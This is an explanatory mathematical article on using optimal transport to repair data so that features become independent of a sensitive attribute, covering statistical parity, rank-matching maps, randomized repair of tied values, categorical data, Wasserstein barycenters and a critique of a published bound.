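# Removing a sensitive attribute from data with optimal transport

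## What it means to remove an attribute from data

Removing a sensitive attribute from a data set means changing the other columns until they carry no information about it. The attribute is usually race, sex or age, which a lender, an employer or a court wants to keep out of its decisions or has to keep out by law. Deleting the attribute's own column is rarely enough, because the remaining columns (the features) differ statistically between groups. Optimal transport, the branch of mathematics that studies how to move one distribution onto another most efficiently, gives a more thorough method. It shifts each group's feature values as little as possible to give all the groups the same distribution.

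Some US judges, for example, see predictions of re-arrest when they set bail. In *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, Johndrow and Lum (2017) studied such predictions using records from Broward County, Florida, collected by the news organization ProPublica. They kept six features for each defendant: age, sex, the number of adult prior offenses, and three counts of juvenile charges. They left race out, but all six features depended on it, and every test of independence gave a p-value below one in a million. They then trained a random forest (a predictor that averages many decision trees) to predict re-arrest from those six features alone, and it put far more African American defendants than others above a 50% risk. Among defendants who were not re-arrested within two years, the model wrongly flagged 24% of African Americans, 13% of Caucasians and 12% of Hispanics (the data set's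 own categories).

A feature that reveals the sensitive attribute is a proxy for it. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as typical proxies in lending. In the Adult data, a widely used set of US census records, the entry "Husband" in the relationship column nearly determines a person's sex. Other features are proxies only in combination. For example, the pages in a browsing history can together reveal a person's gender (*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, 2025). Proxies can also affect the output of language models. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), the loan rates set by the models differed even though the models were given only the name of a university and no mention of race.

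One could delete the proxies as well, of course. In Broward County that would mean deleting all six features.

### Independence and statistical parity

Write X for the features of a record, Z for its sensitive attribute, Y for the label that someone wants to predict (re-arrest, say, or repayment of a loan) and λ for the law of Z, which for a few groups is just the share of the population in each. The conditional law μ_z is the distribution of the features among records with Z = z. (If Z is exact age, which takes a continuum of values, that definition needs more care.) The fairness literature uses the word "repair" for replacing X by a new version

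X̃ = T(X, Z), with X̃ independent of Z.

T takes the sensitive attribute Z as an input, so the operation uses the attribute to remove it. Independence means that every group has the same distribution of features afterwards, called the common law ν.

The payoff is a guarantee about every later prediction. Let f be any rule that computes a prediction from X̃ alone, and let B be any set of possible predictions. Then

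P(f(X̃) ∈ B | Z = z) = P(X̃ ∈ f⁻¹(B) | Z = z)

= P(X̃ ∈ f⁻¹(B)) = P(f(X̃) ∈ B).

The first line restates an event about the prediction as an event about the features, and the second uses independence. So the prediction is also independent of Z, a requirement called statistical parity. Xu and Strohmer (2022) point out in *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* that the argument covers every measurable f, which in practice means any model. It holds however f was fitted, even if the labels in the training data differ between groups. Johndrow and Lum see a practical benefit in this, since an agency could release one repaired data set to several organizations without checking what each builds.

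The guarantee applies only to the repaired data alone, so it no longer holds if an analyst joins the repaired table to even one unrepaired column, such as a ZIP code. The features also have to be jointly independent of Z, since several columns can each be independent of Z while their combination is not.

Independence is a much stronger condition than zero correlation. Sharma built a synthetic feature in which members of a group, 20% of the population, clustered in one narrow range of values. The group made up 91% of the tenth of records where the feature most strongly indicated membership, yet the correlation between the feature and group membership was only 0.02. An analyst who screened features by correlation would have kept this one, and a flexible model could have found that range.

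For yes-or-no decisions there is a common way to score how far a rule g falls short of parity. Let Z = 0 stand for the disadvantaged group and Z = 1 for the other. The disparate impact ratio is

P(g(X) = 1 | Z = 0) / P(g(X) = 1 | Z = 1),

where g(X) = 1 is the good outcome. Parity makes it 1. If a lender approves 30% of one group and 50% of the other, the ratio is 0.6. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, took as their threshold the 80% rule, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had advocated for hiring: a ratio of 0.8 or less counts as disparate impact. The term comes from US law, which separates disparate treatment (using the attribute itself) from disparate impact (a neutral-looking procedure with very unequal results). Deleting the column ends the first and can leave the second untouched.

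### Is parity the right thing to want?

A lending model that excludes race and gender can still misjudge risk in ways that differ by race and gender. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a US online lender whose models exclude both attributes. Loans to Black borrowers earned the lender 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. The researchers then trained their own model on the lender's features, without race or gender. It underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women, so women were probably paying too much for their risk. Adding race and gender to the model fixed the errors.

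So pricing accurately for each group required using Z more, whereas parity requires not using it at all. Coots and colleagues also object to treating ratios of approval rates as evidence of discrimination, because a low ratio may simply reflect a difference in creditworthiness.

Johndrow and Lum argue that in bail decisions, the most reasonable default is to treat racial groups as equal, because there is no trustworthy measure of how they really differ. Police arrest African American drug users at several times the rate of Caucasian users, although public health researchers estimate that the two populations use drugs at about the same rate. Re-arrest is therefore a skewed measure of re-offending, and a model that predicts it accurately will reproduce the skew. The argument seems right for bail, but it is weaker for lending, where the lender at least observes whether borrowers repay.

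Predictions can be independent of Z and still differ between groups in other ways. In Broward County, the repair gave the predicted risks nearly the same distribution for each race, with little loss of predictive performance. The usual measure, the area under the curve, fell from 0.72 to 0.71. It is the chance that a model ranks a random re-arrested person above a random person without a re-arrest. The rates of wrongly flagged people moved closer together, to 18% for African Americans, 22% for Caucasians and 19% for Hispanics. However, the share of flagged people who were re-arrested varied more across the three groups, ranging from 63% to 75% after the repair, compared with 66% to 71% before.

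Xu and Strohmer list the standing criticisms of parity. Enforcing it reduces accuracy. A careless or malicious decision-maker can satisfy it by picking the right number of people from a group but choosing them badly. Parity for a whole group can also hide unequal treatment of a subgroup. Defining Z as the combination of race and sex, instead of race alone, prevents this only for the subgroups one has thought of.

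### How well can anyone still guess Z?

Suppose Z takes two values and someone tries to guess it from the features. Plain accuracy is a poor score for the guesser, because if 95% of records have Z = 1, always guessing 1 is right 95% of the time. The balanced error avoids this by averaging the error rates of the two groups:

½ [P(guess 0 | Z = 1) + P(guess 1 | Z = 0)].

Always guessing 1 now scores 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

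Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, give an exact formula for the lowest balanced error that any classifier can reach. It uses the total variation distance between μ₀ and μ₁, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two laws give to the same event. The formula is

lowest balanced error = ½ (1 − total variation distance).

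In the proof, a classifier is a choice of a set A of feature values on which to guess 1. Its balanced error is ½ [1 − (μ₁(A) − μ₀(A))], which is smallest when μ₁(A) − μ₀(A) is largest. That largest difference is the total variation distance.

With a distance of 0.6, the best possible guesser is wrong 20% of the time. Two bell curves with the same spread are that far apart when their means differ by about 1.7 standard deviations, and the best guesser uses the midpoint between the means as its cutoff. Removing the attribute fully lowers the distance to 0 and raises the error to 50%.

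The formula also puts a limit on how unequal a decision can be. If g approves a share a of the disadvantaged group, its disparate impact ratio is at least

1 / (1 + total variation distance / a).

Any decision that favors one group can be used to predict Z, by guessing 1 whenever the decision is yes. Feldman and colleagues based their test on this link. With a = 0.3, guaranteeing a ratio of 0.8 requires a distance of at most 0.075, at which the best guesser is wrong 46% of the time. Features that predict Z only slightly better than a coin toss can therefore still support a decision that fails the 80% rule. The requirement gets stricter as the share a gets smaller.

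This is hard to test because nobody can try every classifier. Feldman and colleagues trained one to predict Z and measured its balanced error, but any particular classifier's error is at least the true minimum and may be higher. A classifier that fails to predict Z may therefore be a weak classifier. They note that better learning algorithms make the test more sensitive.

### Why the records should move as little as possible

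Independence alone is trivial to achieve. Replacing every feature value with the number 5 makes the data independent of Z. Every prediction from the data then satisfies parity, and the lowest balanced error for predicting Z is 50%, but the data no longer contain any useful information.

Each record's new value must also stay connected to its old one. If we required only a realistic common law ν, we could replace every record with a random draw from ν, and the new table would look plausible but contain no information about Y. The standard way to preserve the connection is to keep the mean squared distance between X and X̃ small. Distance is only a proxy for information, but Johndrow and Lum defend it for models built on linear functions of the features, because small changes in the inputs then lead to only small changes in the predictions.

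We can picture a conditional law μ as a heap of sand spread over the space of feature values, with more sand where there are more records, and ν as a second heap with the same total mass but a different shape. Optimal transport reshapes the first heap into the second.

A transport map T sends all the probability mass at each point to a single new point. Applying T to a distribution μ produces a new distribution, called the push-forward of μ by T. It gives a set B the probability μ(T⁻¹(B)), which is the mass of all the points that T sends into B. Repair needs one map T_z for each value z of Z, and each T_z must push μ_z onto the same distribution ν.

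A transport plan is more permissive than a map. It specifies how much sand goes from each spot to each other spot, and sand from one spot may go to several places. Formally, it is a joint distribution π of a source point x and a target point y, where x has distribution μ and y has distribution ν. If every record in a group has the value 0, and ν puts half its mass at −1 and half at +1, no map can produce ν because it must send all the records to the same value, but a plan can send half the mass to each.

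The Wasserstein distance W2 measures the cheapest plan:

W2(μ, ν)² = minimum over all plans π of ∫ ‖x − y‖² dπ(x, y).

Suppose two records, at 0 and 1, must move to two targets, at 2 and 3. Sending 0 to 2 and 1 to 3 moves each record a distance of 2, so the average squared distance is 4. Sending 0 to 3 and 1 to 2 gives an average of (9 + 1)/2 = 5. The first plan is therefore the best, and W2 = √4 = 2. Squaring the distances penalizes long moves more heavily, so the best plan keeps the two records in their original order.

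Two groups can be close in W2 and still be easy to tell apart. If all of one group sits at 0 and all of the other at 0.001, W2 between them is 0.001, but the total variation distance is 1, and anyone who sees a value can guess its group without error. W2 measures how far the data must move to make the groups match, while total variation measures how well the groups can be told apart. Del Barrio and colleagues call total variation the natural distance for fairness, but turn to W2 because total variation is hard to compute with.

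### Brenier's theorem

Many maps can turn one probability distribution into another. For example, rotating a perfectly round cloud of points a quarter turn about its center leaves its shape unchanged, though nearly every point moves. The optimal map moves the points as little as possible, which in this case means leaving them all in place. Brenier's theorem, which Del Barrio and colleagues state in a convenient form, identifies the optimal map in general.

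Let μ and ν be distributions on d-dimensional space with finite mean squared length, and suppose μ has a density. (It is enough that μ puts no mass on sets of dimension d − 1 or lower, such as points on a line or curves in a plane.) Then there is exactly one optimal plan for squared distance, and it is a map T that sends all the mass at each point to one destination. T is the gradient of a convex function φ, and it is the only such gradient that pushes μ onto ν, apart from changes on a set of probability zero.

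In one dimension, the gradient of a convex function never decreases, so T preserves order, as in the example with two records. In higher dimensions there is no single order to preserve, but it remains true that swapping the destinations of two records cannot lower the total cost. That is, (x − x′) · (T(x) − T(x′)) ≥ 0 for any two records x and x′. A shift T(x) = x + c satisfies this condition because it is the gradient of the convex function ½‖x‖² + c · x.

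By the theorem, choosing ν determines the repair maps T_z, provided each μ_z has a density. The usual choice of ν is the barycenter, the distribution with the smallest weighted average of squared W2 distances to the group distributions.

The density condition fails in the Broward County data because sex takes two values and the four criminal-record features are counts, so many defendants share exactly the same value. Johndrow and Lum had to assign defendants with the same value to different repaired values at random, which makes their repair a plan rather than a map. They averaged predictions over 50 randomly repaired data sets so that no one's score would depend on a single random draw.

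### Where the approach came from

Feldman and colleagues started from Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that hired on the basis of intelligence tests and high school diplomas, both strongly correlated with race. They recast disparate impact as a question of whether Z can be predicted from the rest of the data, and proposed repairing the data when it can. Their method handles only numerical features, one at a time. They measured usefulness as one minus the balanced error in predicting the label. Full repair lowered this score from about 74% to 72% on the Adult data, with sex as the sensitive attribute, but from about 72% to 50%, the level of random guessing, on a German credit data set with age as the attribute.

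Johndrow and Lum extended the method to counts and categories, and adjusted the features in sequence to make the whole set independent of Z, not just each column. Del Barrio, Gamboa, Gordaliza and Loubes then used Brenier's maps to move several features at once, and gave a theoretical argument for using the barycenter as the target. For a single numerical feature with a density, all three methods move records by matching ranks and differ only in their target distribution.

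## Matching ranks: the map for a single feature

When the data have only one numerical feature, such as a test score, the optimal transport map has an explicit formula. The map gives each person the value whose rank in the common distribution equals the rank of their old value in their own group. For instance, someone who scored above 30% of their group gets the value that lies above 30% of the common distribution.

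Let F_z be the distribution function of the feature in group z, so that F_z(x) is the share of the group with a value of x or less. This share, a number between 0 and 1, is the rank of x. Let G be the distribution function of the common law ν. Its quantile function G⁻¹ turns ranks back into values: G⁻¹(u) is the smallest t for which G(t) ≥ u. The map is

T_z(x) = G⁻¹(F_z(x)).

Suppose for now that each individual value has probability zero, so that ties never occur. Then the ranks are uniform between 0 and 1 in every group, so 30% of each group have ranks up to 0.3 and 70% have ranks up to 0.7. Converting values to ranks therefore already removes Z. The second step, G⁻¹, only puts the ranks back on a useful scale, and it cannot reintroduce Z because it is the same function for everyone.

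Take two groups of four people, and let the common law be the average of the two scores at each rank:

| Rank in own group | Group A | Group B | New score in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| Second | 60 | 44 | 52 |
| Third | 70 | 52 | 61 |
| Highest | 80 | 64 | 72 |

Everyone in A loses 5 to 9 points, and everyone in B gains 5 to 9. The map preserves the order within each group but can reverse the order of two people from different groups. The person in A with 60 drops to 52, while the person in B with 52 rises to 61. Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann (2017) point out in *Matching Code and Law* that when the groups' scores differ, as they typically do, the only way to hide the group, treat similar scores similarly and never reverse the order of two people is to give everybody the same score.

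### Why keeping ranks minimizes movement

Take two records a ≤ b and two targets c ≤ d. Crossing them over (a to d, b to c) costs more than keeping them in order, and the difference is

(a − d)² + (b − c)² − (a − c)² − (b − d)² = 2(b − a)(d − c) ≥ 0.

So uncrossing a pair never increases the average squared move. Any assignment that is out of order contains a crossed pair, and uncrossing pairs one after another eventually sorts the whole assignment. The sorted assignment therefore has the smallest average squared move. In group B above, that average is 58.5, and it would be 382.5 if the people with 40 and 64 swapped destinations.

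The same pairing works for whole distributions, and it gives a formula for the Wasserstein distance:

W2(μ_z, ν)² = ∫₀¹ (F_z⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u))² du.

The map T_z attains this cost because each x equals F_z⁻¹(u), where u = F_z(x) is its rank, and T_z moves it to G⁻¹(u). The squared distance moved is (F_z⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u))², and since ranks are uniform within the group, averaging over the group is the same as averaging over uniform u. In one dimension, two distributions can therefore be compared by comparing their quantile curves.

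Sorting is also optimal for some costs other than squared distance. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) uses a general condition for this, which is that the cost c(x, y) of moving x to y has a negative mixed second derivative ∂²c/∂x∂y. For squared distance, (x − y)², this derivative is −2. With absolute distance, sorting is still optimal, but other assignments can tie with it. For example, moving records at 0 and 1 to 2 and 3 takes 4 units in total whether the records keep their order or swap it.

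### Median or mean

The formula for T_z works with any common law, so G remains to be chosen. Feldman and colleagues took the median of the groups' values at each rank:

G⁻¹(u) = median over z of F_z⁻¹(u).

They proved that this choice minimizes the sum of the groups' earthmover distances to the common law. The earthmover distance is the counterpart of W2 for absolute instead of squared moves, and in one dimension it equals ∫₀¹ |F_z⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)| du. One can therefore choose the best value at each rank separately, and the value with the smallest sum of absolute deviations is a median. With squared moves, the best value at each rank is the mean, weighted by the groups' shares of the population:

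G⁻¹(u) = Σ_z λ_z F_z⁻¹(u).

This is the barycenter in one dimension. Del Barrio and colleagues describe the common distribution in the earlier papers as the mean of the quantile functions, but the original lemma is about the median.

With two groups, the distinction between the median and the mean nearly disappears, because every number between two values is a median of them and the usual convention picks the midpoint. Feldman and colleagues illustrate their method with invented SAT scores that follow bell curves. Women's scores have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. The common distribution has a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A man with 500 and a woman with 750, each two standard deviations above their group's mean, both get 625. The map also changes the gaps between people of the same sex. Two men who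 were 20 points apart end up 30 apart, and two women who were 20 apart end up 15 apart.

With three groups, the two rules can differ a lot. If the values at some rank are 40, 50 and 90, the median is 50 and the mean (with equal weights) is 60. Raising the 90 to 200 would leave the median at 50 but raise the mean to nearly 97. Feldman and colleagues also count every group equally, whereas the weighted mean is closer to the values of the larger groups. If group A in the table made up 80% of the population, the lowest new score would be 48 instead of 45.

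Zehlike and colleagues prefer squared moves because they expect a score to lose usefulness at an increasing rate as it gets further from the truth. That is plausible for credit scores, but it is an assumption about the person using them. The choice is easier in fair regression, which applies the rank map to a model's predictions instead of its inputs, because the analyst already has a measure of error. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, show that the best common quantile function minimizes the expected error at each rank separately. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual error measure for predicted probabilities, both lead to the weighted mean. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) had already shown this for squared error. Absolute error leads to a median that also depends on the noise in the label and usually has no formula.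 Someone who repairs features for unknown later uses has no single error measure on which to base the choice.

Groups rarely have the same number of members, so Feldman and colleagues divide each group into quantile buckets, using as many buckets as the smallest group has members. For each quantile, they take the median of the matching bucket in every group, then replace all the values in those buckets with the median of these medians. If the smallest group has 40 members, the repaired column has at most 40 different values, however large the other groups are.

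### Models that use only the order of values

Johndrow and Lum suggest a third option for the common distribution, which is to use the feature's distribution in the whole data set so that later researchers can still see it. They add that for many models the choice hardly matters.

Suppose one agency publishes G⁻¹(U) and another publishes H⁻¹(U), where U is the person's rank within the group and both common laws are continuous. The two columns contain different numbers but list the people in the same order. A decision tree splits records by whether a feature exceeds a cutoff, and every cutoff in the first column has a counterpart in the second that produces the same split. A random forest of such trees can therefore divide the training records in exactly the same way under either law. This equivalence fails if the common law has only a few distinct values, because different ranks then receive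 the same value. It also doesn't hold for linear and logistic regression, which use the distances between values. But Johndrow and Lum note that analysts often transform a feature before fitting these models, which would undo the scale chosen for the repair.

For new records the equivalence is only approximate. Galili and Meilijson (2016), in *Splitting matters*, found that several R packages, including randomForest, place a cutoff halfway between two neighboring training values. If those values are 2 and 10, the cutoff is 6, and a new record with the value 7 falls on the upper side. If we square the feature first, the cutoff is halfway between 4 and 100, at 52, and the same record (now 49) falls on the lower side. Other packages, such as ranger and xgboost, used the lower of the two values and did not have this problem. In Galili and Meilijson's calculations, a misplaced cutoff misclassified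 up to 9% of new records when the split was based on 10 observations, and about 1% when it was based on 100. Using the ranks themselves as the feature cut the error of trees with midpoint cutoffs by up to about half on average, which is a reason to choose a uniform common law for such software.

### Features with repeated values

The rank map relies on there being no ties. Consider a feature that takes only the values 0 and 1, and suppose 60% of group A have a 1 but only 20% of group B do. A deterministic map sends all the ones in a group to one value and all the zeros to one value. In A this gives two values with shares of 60% and 40%, and in B two values with shares of 20% and 80%. No relabeling makes these agree. The only shared law is a constant, which wipes out the feature. (If B's share had been 40%, swapping its zeros and ones would have worked on paper, but a 1 would then have meant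 opposite things in the two groups.)

Randomizing solves the problem. To give both groups a share of 40%, keep each 1 in A with probability 2/3 and turn it into a 0 otherwise. In B, keep all the ones and turn each 0 into a 1 with probability 1/4. The shares of ones become

A: 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4

B: 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.4.

One fifth of each group changes value, and no method could reach this target by changing fewer.

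Johndrow and Lum's algorithm extends the idea to any ordered feature. The distribution function F_z jumps at a repeated value x, from the share of the group strictly below x to the share at or below x. For each person with that value, the algorithm

1. draws a rank U uniformly from the interval covered by the jump, and
2. sets the new value to G⁻¹(U).

The intervals for different values fit together without gaps, and each interval's length equals the share of people who draw from it. The ranks are therefore uniform in every group, as in the continuous case. Since F_z⁻¹(U) is still the person's original value, the transport cost is again the smallest possible.

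In the example, the ones in A cover the ranks from 0.4 to 1. Under the common law, ranks above 0.6 correspond to a 1, so a person in A with a 1 keeps it with probability 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. The zeros in B cover the ranks from 0 to 0.8, and they become ones with probability 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. If a feature has no ties, each value has a single rank instead of a range, and the algorithm becomes the ordinary rank map.

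For ranks between 0.4 and 0.8, A's value is 1 and B's is 0, so averaging the quantile functions gives 0.5. The barycenter of the two yes-or-no distributions therefore has three values, and 40% of people would get 0.5. Using it halves the average squared move, from 0.2 to 0.1, but a judge can't interpret half a prior conviction. Johndrow and Lum avoid this by using the overall distribution, which contains only values that occur in the data.

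### Should luck decide?

Two people in the same group with the same record can now receive different values, and perhaps different decisions. That is hard to defend to the person who gets the worse decision. But for a discrete feature on its own, the only deterministic alternative is to make the feature constant.

The effect of luck is also limited. Each person draws a rank only from the interval of people in their group with the same original value, so nobody ends up below a group member who started lower. If 1% of a group share a score, the draw moves each of them by at most one percentile. Zehlike and colleagues observe that ties are rare when the evaluation is fine-grained enough, and suggest adding some noise to the raw scores if too many people still tie. This works for a test score or a credit score, but not for sex or a count of juvenile charges, where the draw can change a plain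 fact about someone.

Averaging each person's predictions over many random repairs, as Johndrow and Lum did, makes them depend less on chance, but the averages can reveal which group a person belongs to. Suppose that in the binary example, a person's prediction is the repaired value. Over many draws, people in A average 2/3 if they started with a 1 and 0 if they started with a 0. People in B average 1 if they started with a 1 and 1/4 if they started with a 0. Both groups have the same overall mean of 0.4, but anyone who sees a person's average can tell which group they came from. A lender who approves everyone above 0.5 would approve 60% of A and 20% of B, the same gap as in the original data.

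This is unavoidable because the long-run average is a deterministic function of the group and the original value, and we have just seen that no such function works unless it is constant. Using a single draw per person keeps statistical parity, but each person's result still depends on luck. The conflict is milder when the model also uses a continuous feature, such as age. In Broward County, Johndrow and Lum used averages for individual predictions and still found nearly identical risk distributions for each race.

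### Categories without an order

Occupations and loan purposes have no natural order, so their values cannot be ranked. Feldman and colleagues dropped such columns. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, treated all pairs of different categories as equally far apart. Moving a nurse to "doctor" is then the same distance as moving a nurse to "driver", and the repair with the smallest total distance changes as few people as possible. They took the median of the groups' shares for each category and used a standard network-flow algorithm to decide how many people to move from each category to each other category. The medians need not add up to 100%. If three groups have shares of (60, 30, 10), (30, 10, 60) and (10, 60, 30), each category's median is 30% and a tenth of the people are left over. They reassigned these records at random.

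In *Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals*, Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2025) replace each category with a list of probabilities and transport the lists instead. They map one group onto the other to find what a woman's record would look like if she were a man, but the same steps could send both groups to a common distribution. The probabilities come from a classifier that predicts the category from the person's other features. Each list is a point in the simplex, the set of all lists of nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. For one woman in the German Credit data who had borrowed to buy equipment, the classifier gave 11.4% for cars, 79.3% for equipment and 9.3% for other purposes.

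The second step transports these lists in one of two ways. The simpler way takes logarithms of ratios of the probabilities, treats the results as bell-shaped in each group, and uses the known optimal map between bell curves. With two categories, this means matching the means and standard deviations of the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), as in the SAT example. With more categories, the rescaling uses a matrix. The woman's list became 15.8%, 69.5% and 14.7%.

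The other version stays on the simplex and charges

c(p, q) = log( (1/d) Σ qᵢ/pᵢ ) − (1/d) Σ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

for moving a list p to a list q, where d is the number of categories. The cost is zero only when p = q, and it depends on ratios, so going from 1% to 2% counts as a doubling. No explicit map is known for this cost, and a linear program matches the people in the two samples instead. It matched the same woman to three men, with about 91% of the weight on two who had also borrowed for equipment.

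To return to categories, we can pick the most probable category from each list or draw one at random from it. If the lists are independent of Z, the resulting categories are too.

The results depend heavily on the classifier. In the Adult data, 62% of men are married, 27% never married and 12% separated, compared with 14%, 44% and 41% of women. With a crude classifier, the women's transported lists had nearly the same distribution as the men's. With a more accurate one, their averages were 67%, 25% and 8%, which is further from the men's percentages. Fernandes Machado and colleagues suspect this happens because accurate classifiers produce probabilities close to 0 and 1, where the log-ratios are far from bell-shaped.

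A bigger drawback for repair is that the list depends only on the person's other features. Two people who differ only in their category get the same list, so anything that the category alone revealed about Y is lost. In one of the simpler German Credit models, the list for a borrower who had bought a car gave probabilities of 40.9% for cars and 42.4% for equipment, so picking the most probable category would have changed the loan's purpose before any transport took place. Reassigning categories directly preserves more of this information. If the Adult repair aimed for the midpoint between the men's and women's shares, about three quarters of each sex would keep their real marital status, and the other quarter would be chosen at random.

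## Choosing the common distribution

The repaired data are independent of Z whichever common distribution ν the groups share, so the choice of ν depends mainly on how far the records must move and how well the repaired data still predict Y. The usual candidates are the barycenter, which minimizes the average squared distance records move; the pooled distribution of X over the whole data set, which Johndrow and Lum used; and one group's own distribution. The last is the simplest because that group's records stay unchanged.

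### The cost of each candidate

Suppose a feature follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 in each of two equal-sized groups, with mean 0 in the first and 4 in the second. The barycenter is the same bell curve centered at 2. Every record moves by 2, so the average squared move is 4. If we use the first group's distribution instead, half the records stay put and the other half move by 4, so the average squared move is 8.

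The pooled law has a transport cost of about 5.65. It has peaks at 0 and 4, so each group has to split in the middle to fill both. Two people at the 40th and 60th percentiles of the same group go from 0.5 apart to 2.3 apart, whereas the barycenter keeps them 0.5 apart.

With a single feature, there is an exact formula for how much more any other target costs than the barycenter. Let q_z(u) be the value at rank u in group z, g(u) the value at rank u under a candidate ν, and λ_z the share of group z. The barycenter ν̄ has the value q̄(u) = Σ λ_z q_z(u) at rank u. For each u,

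Σ λ_z (q_z − g)² = Σ λ_z (q_z − q̄)² + (q̄ − g)².

This is the usual split of squared deviations around a mean. The cross term, 2(q̄ − g) Σ λ_z (q_z − q̄), vanishes because deviations from a weighted mean add up to zero. Averaging over all ranks turns each squared difference into a squared W2 distance:

Σ λ_z W2(μ_z, ν)² = Σ λ_z W2(μ_z, ν̄)² + W2(ν̄, ν)².

The first term on the right does not depend on ν, so the transport cost of any other target exceeds the barycenter's by exactly the squared distance between that target and the barycenter. In the example, the first group's law is at distance 2 from the barycenter, so its transport cost is 4 + 2² = 8. The formula also implies that if we pick one group's law at random as the target, with probability equal to the group's share, the expected transport cost is exactly twice the barycenter's.

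The average cost does not show how far each group moves. Suppose the group with mean 0 makes up 90% of the population. The barycenter is then centered at 0.4, and its cost is only 1.44, but members of the minority move by 3.6 and members of the majority by 0.4. Using the majority's distribution instead would cost 1.6, hardly more. So when one group is small, the barycenter is nearly the majority's distribution. An analyst who dislikes this can weight the groups equally, as Feldman and colleagues did. Everyone then moves by 2, and the cost rises to 4.

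The barycenter also depends on the scale of the feature. If two equally large groups have incomes of $20,000 and $80,000 at some rank, averaging the incomes gives $50,000, while averaging their logarithms and converting back gives $40,000. Each is the barycenter's value at that rank, the first when changes in income are measured in dollars and the second when they are measured in percentages. The choice of scale matters mainly for linear models.

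### Existence and uniqueness

With several features there are no quantile functions to average, so it is less obvious that a barycenter exists. Agueh and Carlier (2010), in *Barycenters in the Wasserstein space*, proved that one exists for any finite number of groups whose distributions have finite mean squared length. They take a sequence of distributions whose costs approach the lowest possible value. Their mean squared lengths stay bounded, so no mass can escape to infinity, and a subsequence converges to a distribution with the lowest cost.

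The barycenter is also unique if at least one group's law meets the condition of Brenier's theorem, for instance by having a density. Agueh and Carlier show that one and the same map, the gradient of a convex function, must push that group's law onto every barycenter. A single map produces only one push-forward, so there can be only one barycenter. (With one feature, uniqueness needs no such condition, because by the formula above any other distribution costs strictly more.)

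Without the condition, there can be several barycenters, and their usefulness can differ a lot. Suppose two features each take the values −1 and 1 equally often, always with the same sign in group A and always with opposite signs in group B. Each record in A is then at distance 2 from both kinds of record in B, so every way of pairing A with B gives the same total distance. If we pair records that agree on the first feature and move them to their midpoints, the common distribution consists of the points (−1, 0) and (1, 0), whereas pairing records that agree on the second feature gives (0, −1) and (0, 1).

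Both targets are barycenters for groups of equal size, with an average squared move of 1, so the amount of movement gives no reason to prefer either. But if the label Y is the first feature, the first target preserves it perfectly, while the second makes it impossible to predict Y better than by tossing a coin.

The same example shows that the exact formula fails for several features. If ν̄ is the first barycenter and ν the second, the left side is 1 and the right side is 1 + 2 = 3. In general, the left side is never larger than the right. Agueh and Carlier trace the difficulty to the curvature of the space of distributions. Mathematicians already had a theory of barycenters for flat and negatively curved spaces, but the space of distributions does not behave like either.

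### From movement to classification errors

Del Barrio and colleagues offered an argument, for yes-or-no labels, that short moves preserve what matters for predicting Y. Let m_z(x) be the probability that Y = 1 for a record with features x in group z. Assume that m_z is K-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most K per unit of distance. The best classifier that uses both X and Z predicts 1 whenever m_z(x) is above ½.

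Now apply the same rule to the repaired value T_z(x).

1. The guess changes only if m_z(x) and m_z(T_z(x)) lie on opposite sides of ½.
2. A changed guess raises the chance of an error by |2m_z(x) − 1|. Since ½ lies between the two probabilities, this is at most 2|m_z(x) − m_z(T_z(x))|.
3. By the Lipschitz assumption, that is at most 2K times the distance moved.

Averaging over the population gives

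added error ≤ 2K √(E‖X − X̃‖²),

because the mean distance is never larger than the root mean squared distance. (Del Barrio and colleagues have the slightly worse constant 2√2.) Optimal maps to the barycenter make the right side as small as possible.

For two groups, the smallest value has a simple form. Suppose the optimal map from group 0 to group 1 sends x to y. Both records then move to the point λ₀x + λ₁y, so the first covers a fraction λ₁ of the distance between them and the second a fraction λ₀. The average squared move is

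(λ₀λ₁² + λ₁λ₀²) W2(μ₀, μ₁)² = λ₀λ₁ W2(μ₀, μ₁)².

The bound is therefore proportional to √(λ₀λ₁) W2(μ₀, μ₁). The last line of the 2018 preprint omits the square root and gives λ₀λ₁ W2(μ₀, μ₁)². For groups of equal size with W2(μ₀, μ₁) = 0.1, this changes the factor from 0.05 to 0.0025, which makes the bound look 20 times tighter than it is.

The preprint also states the bound in terms of W2(μ_z, ν) instead of how far the map moves the data, and the two agree only for optimal maps. Suppose a feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups, and m_z(x) = x. Let the map double each value and drop the whole-number part, so that 0.3 and 0.8 both become 0.6. The distribution stays the same, so the W2 distance is 0 and the bound would rule out any loss. But the lowest possible error rate rises from 25% to 37.5%, because people with very different chances now share a value.

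The proof has a more serious gap. Del Barrio and colleagues state the theorem for classifiers that use only the repaired features X̃, but the classifier in the proof also uses Z, since it compares m_z(T_z(x)) with ½ for the person's own group z. Suppose the two groups are equally large, X is already independent of Z, and Y = 1 for 10% of one group and 90% of the other, whatever their features. Nothing has to move, so the bound is 0. Yet the lowest possible error rate is 10% for a classifier that uses Z and 50% for one that doesn't.

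So the theorem is false as stated. The bound holds if m_z is the same function in both groups. It also holds for a classifier that takes Z as an input along with the repaired data, but then statistical parity is no longer guaranteed. For a classifier without Z, the bound needs an extra term for the gap between m₀ and m₁.

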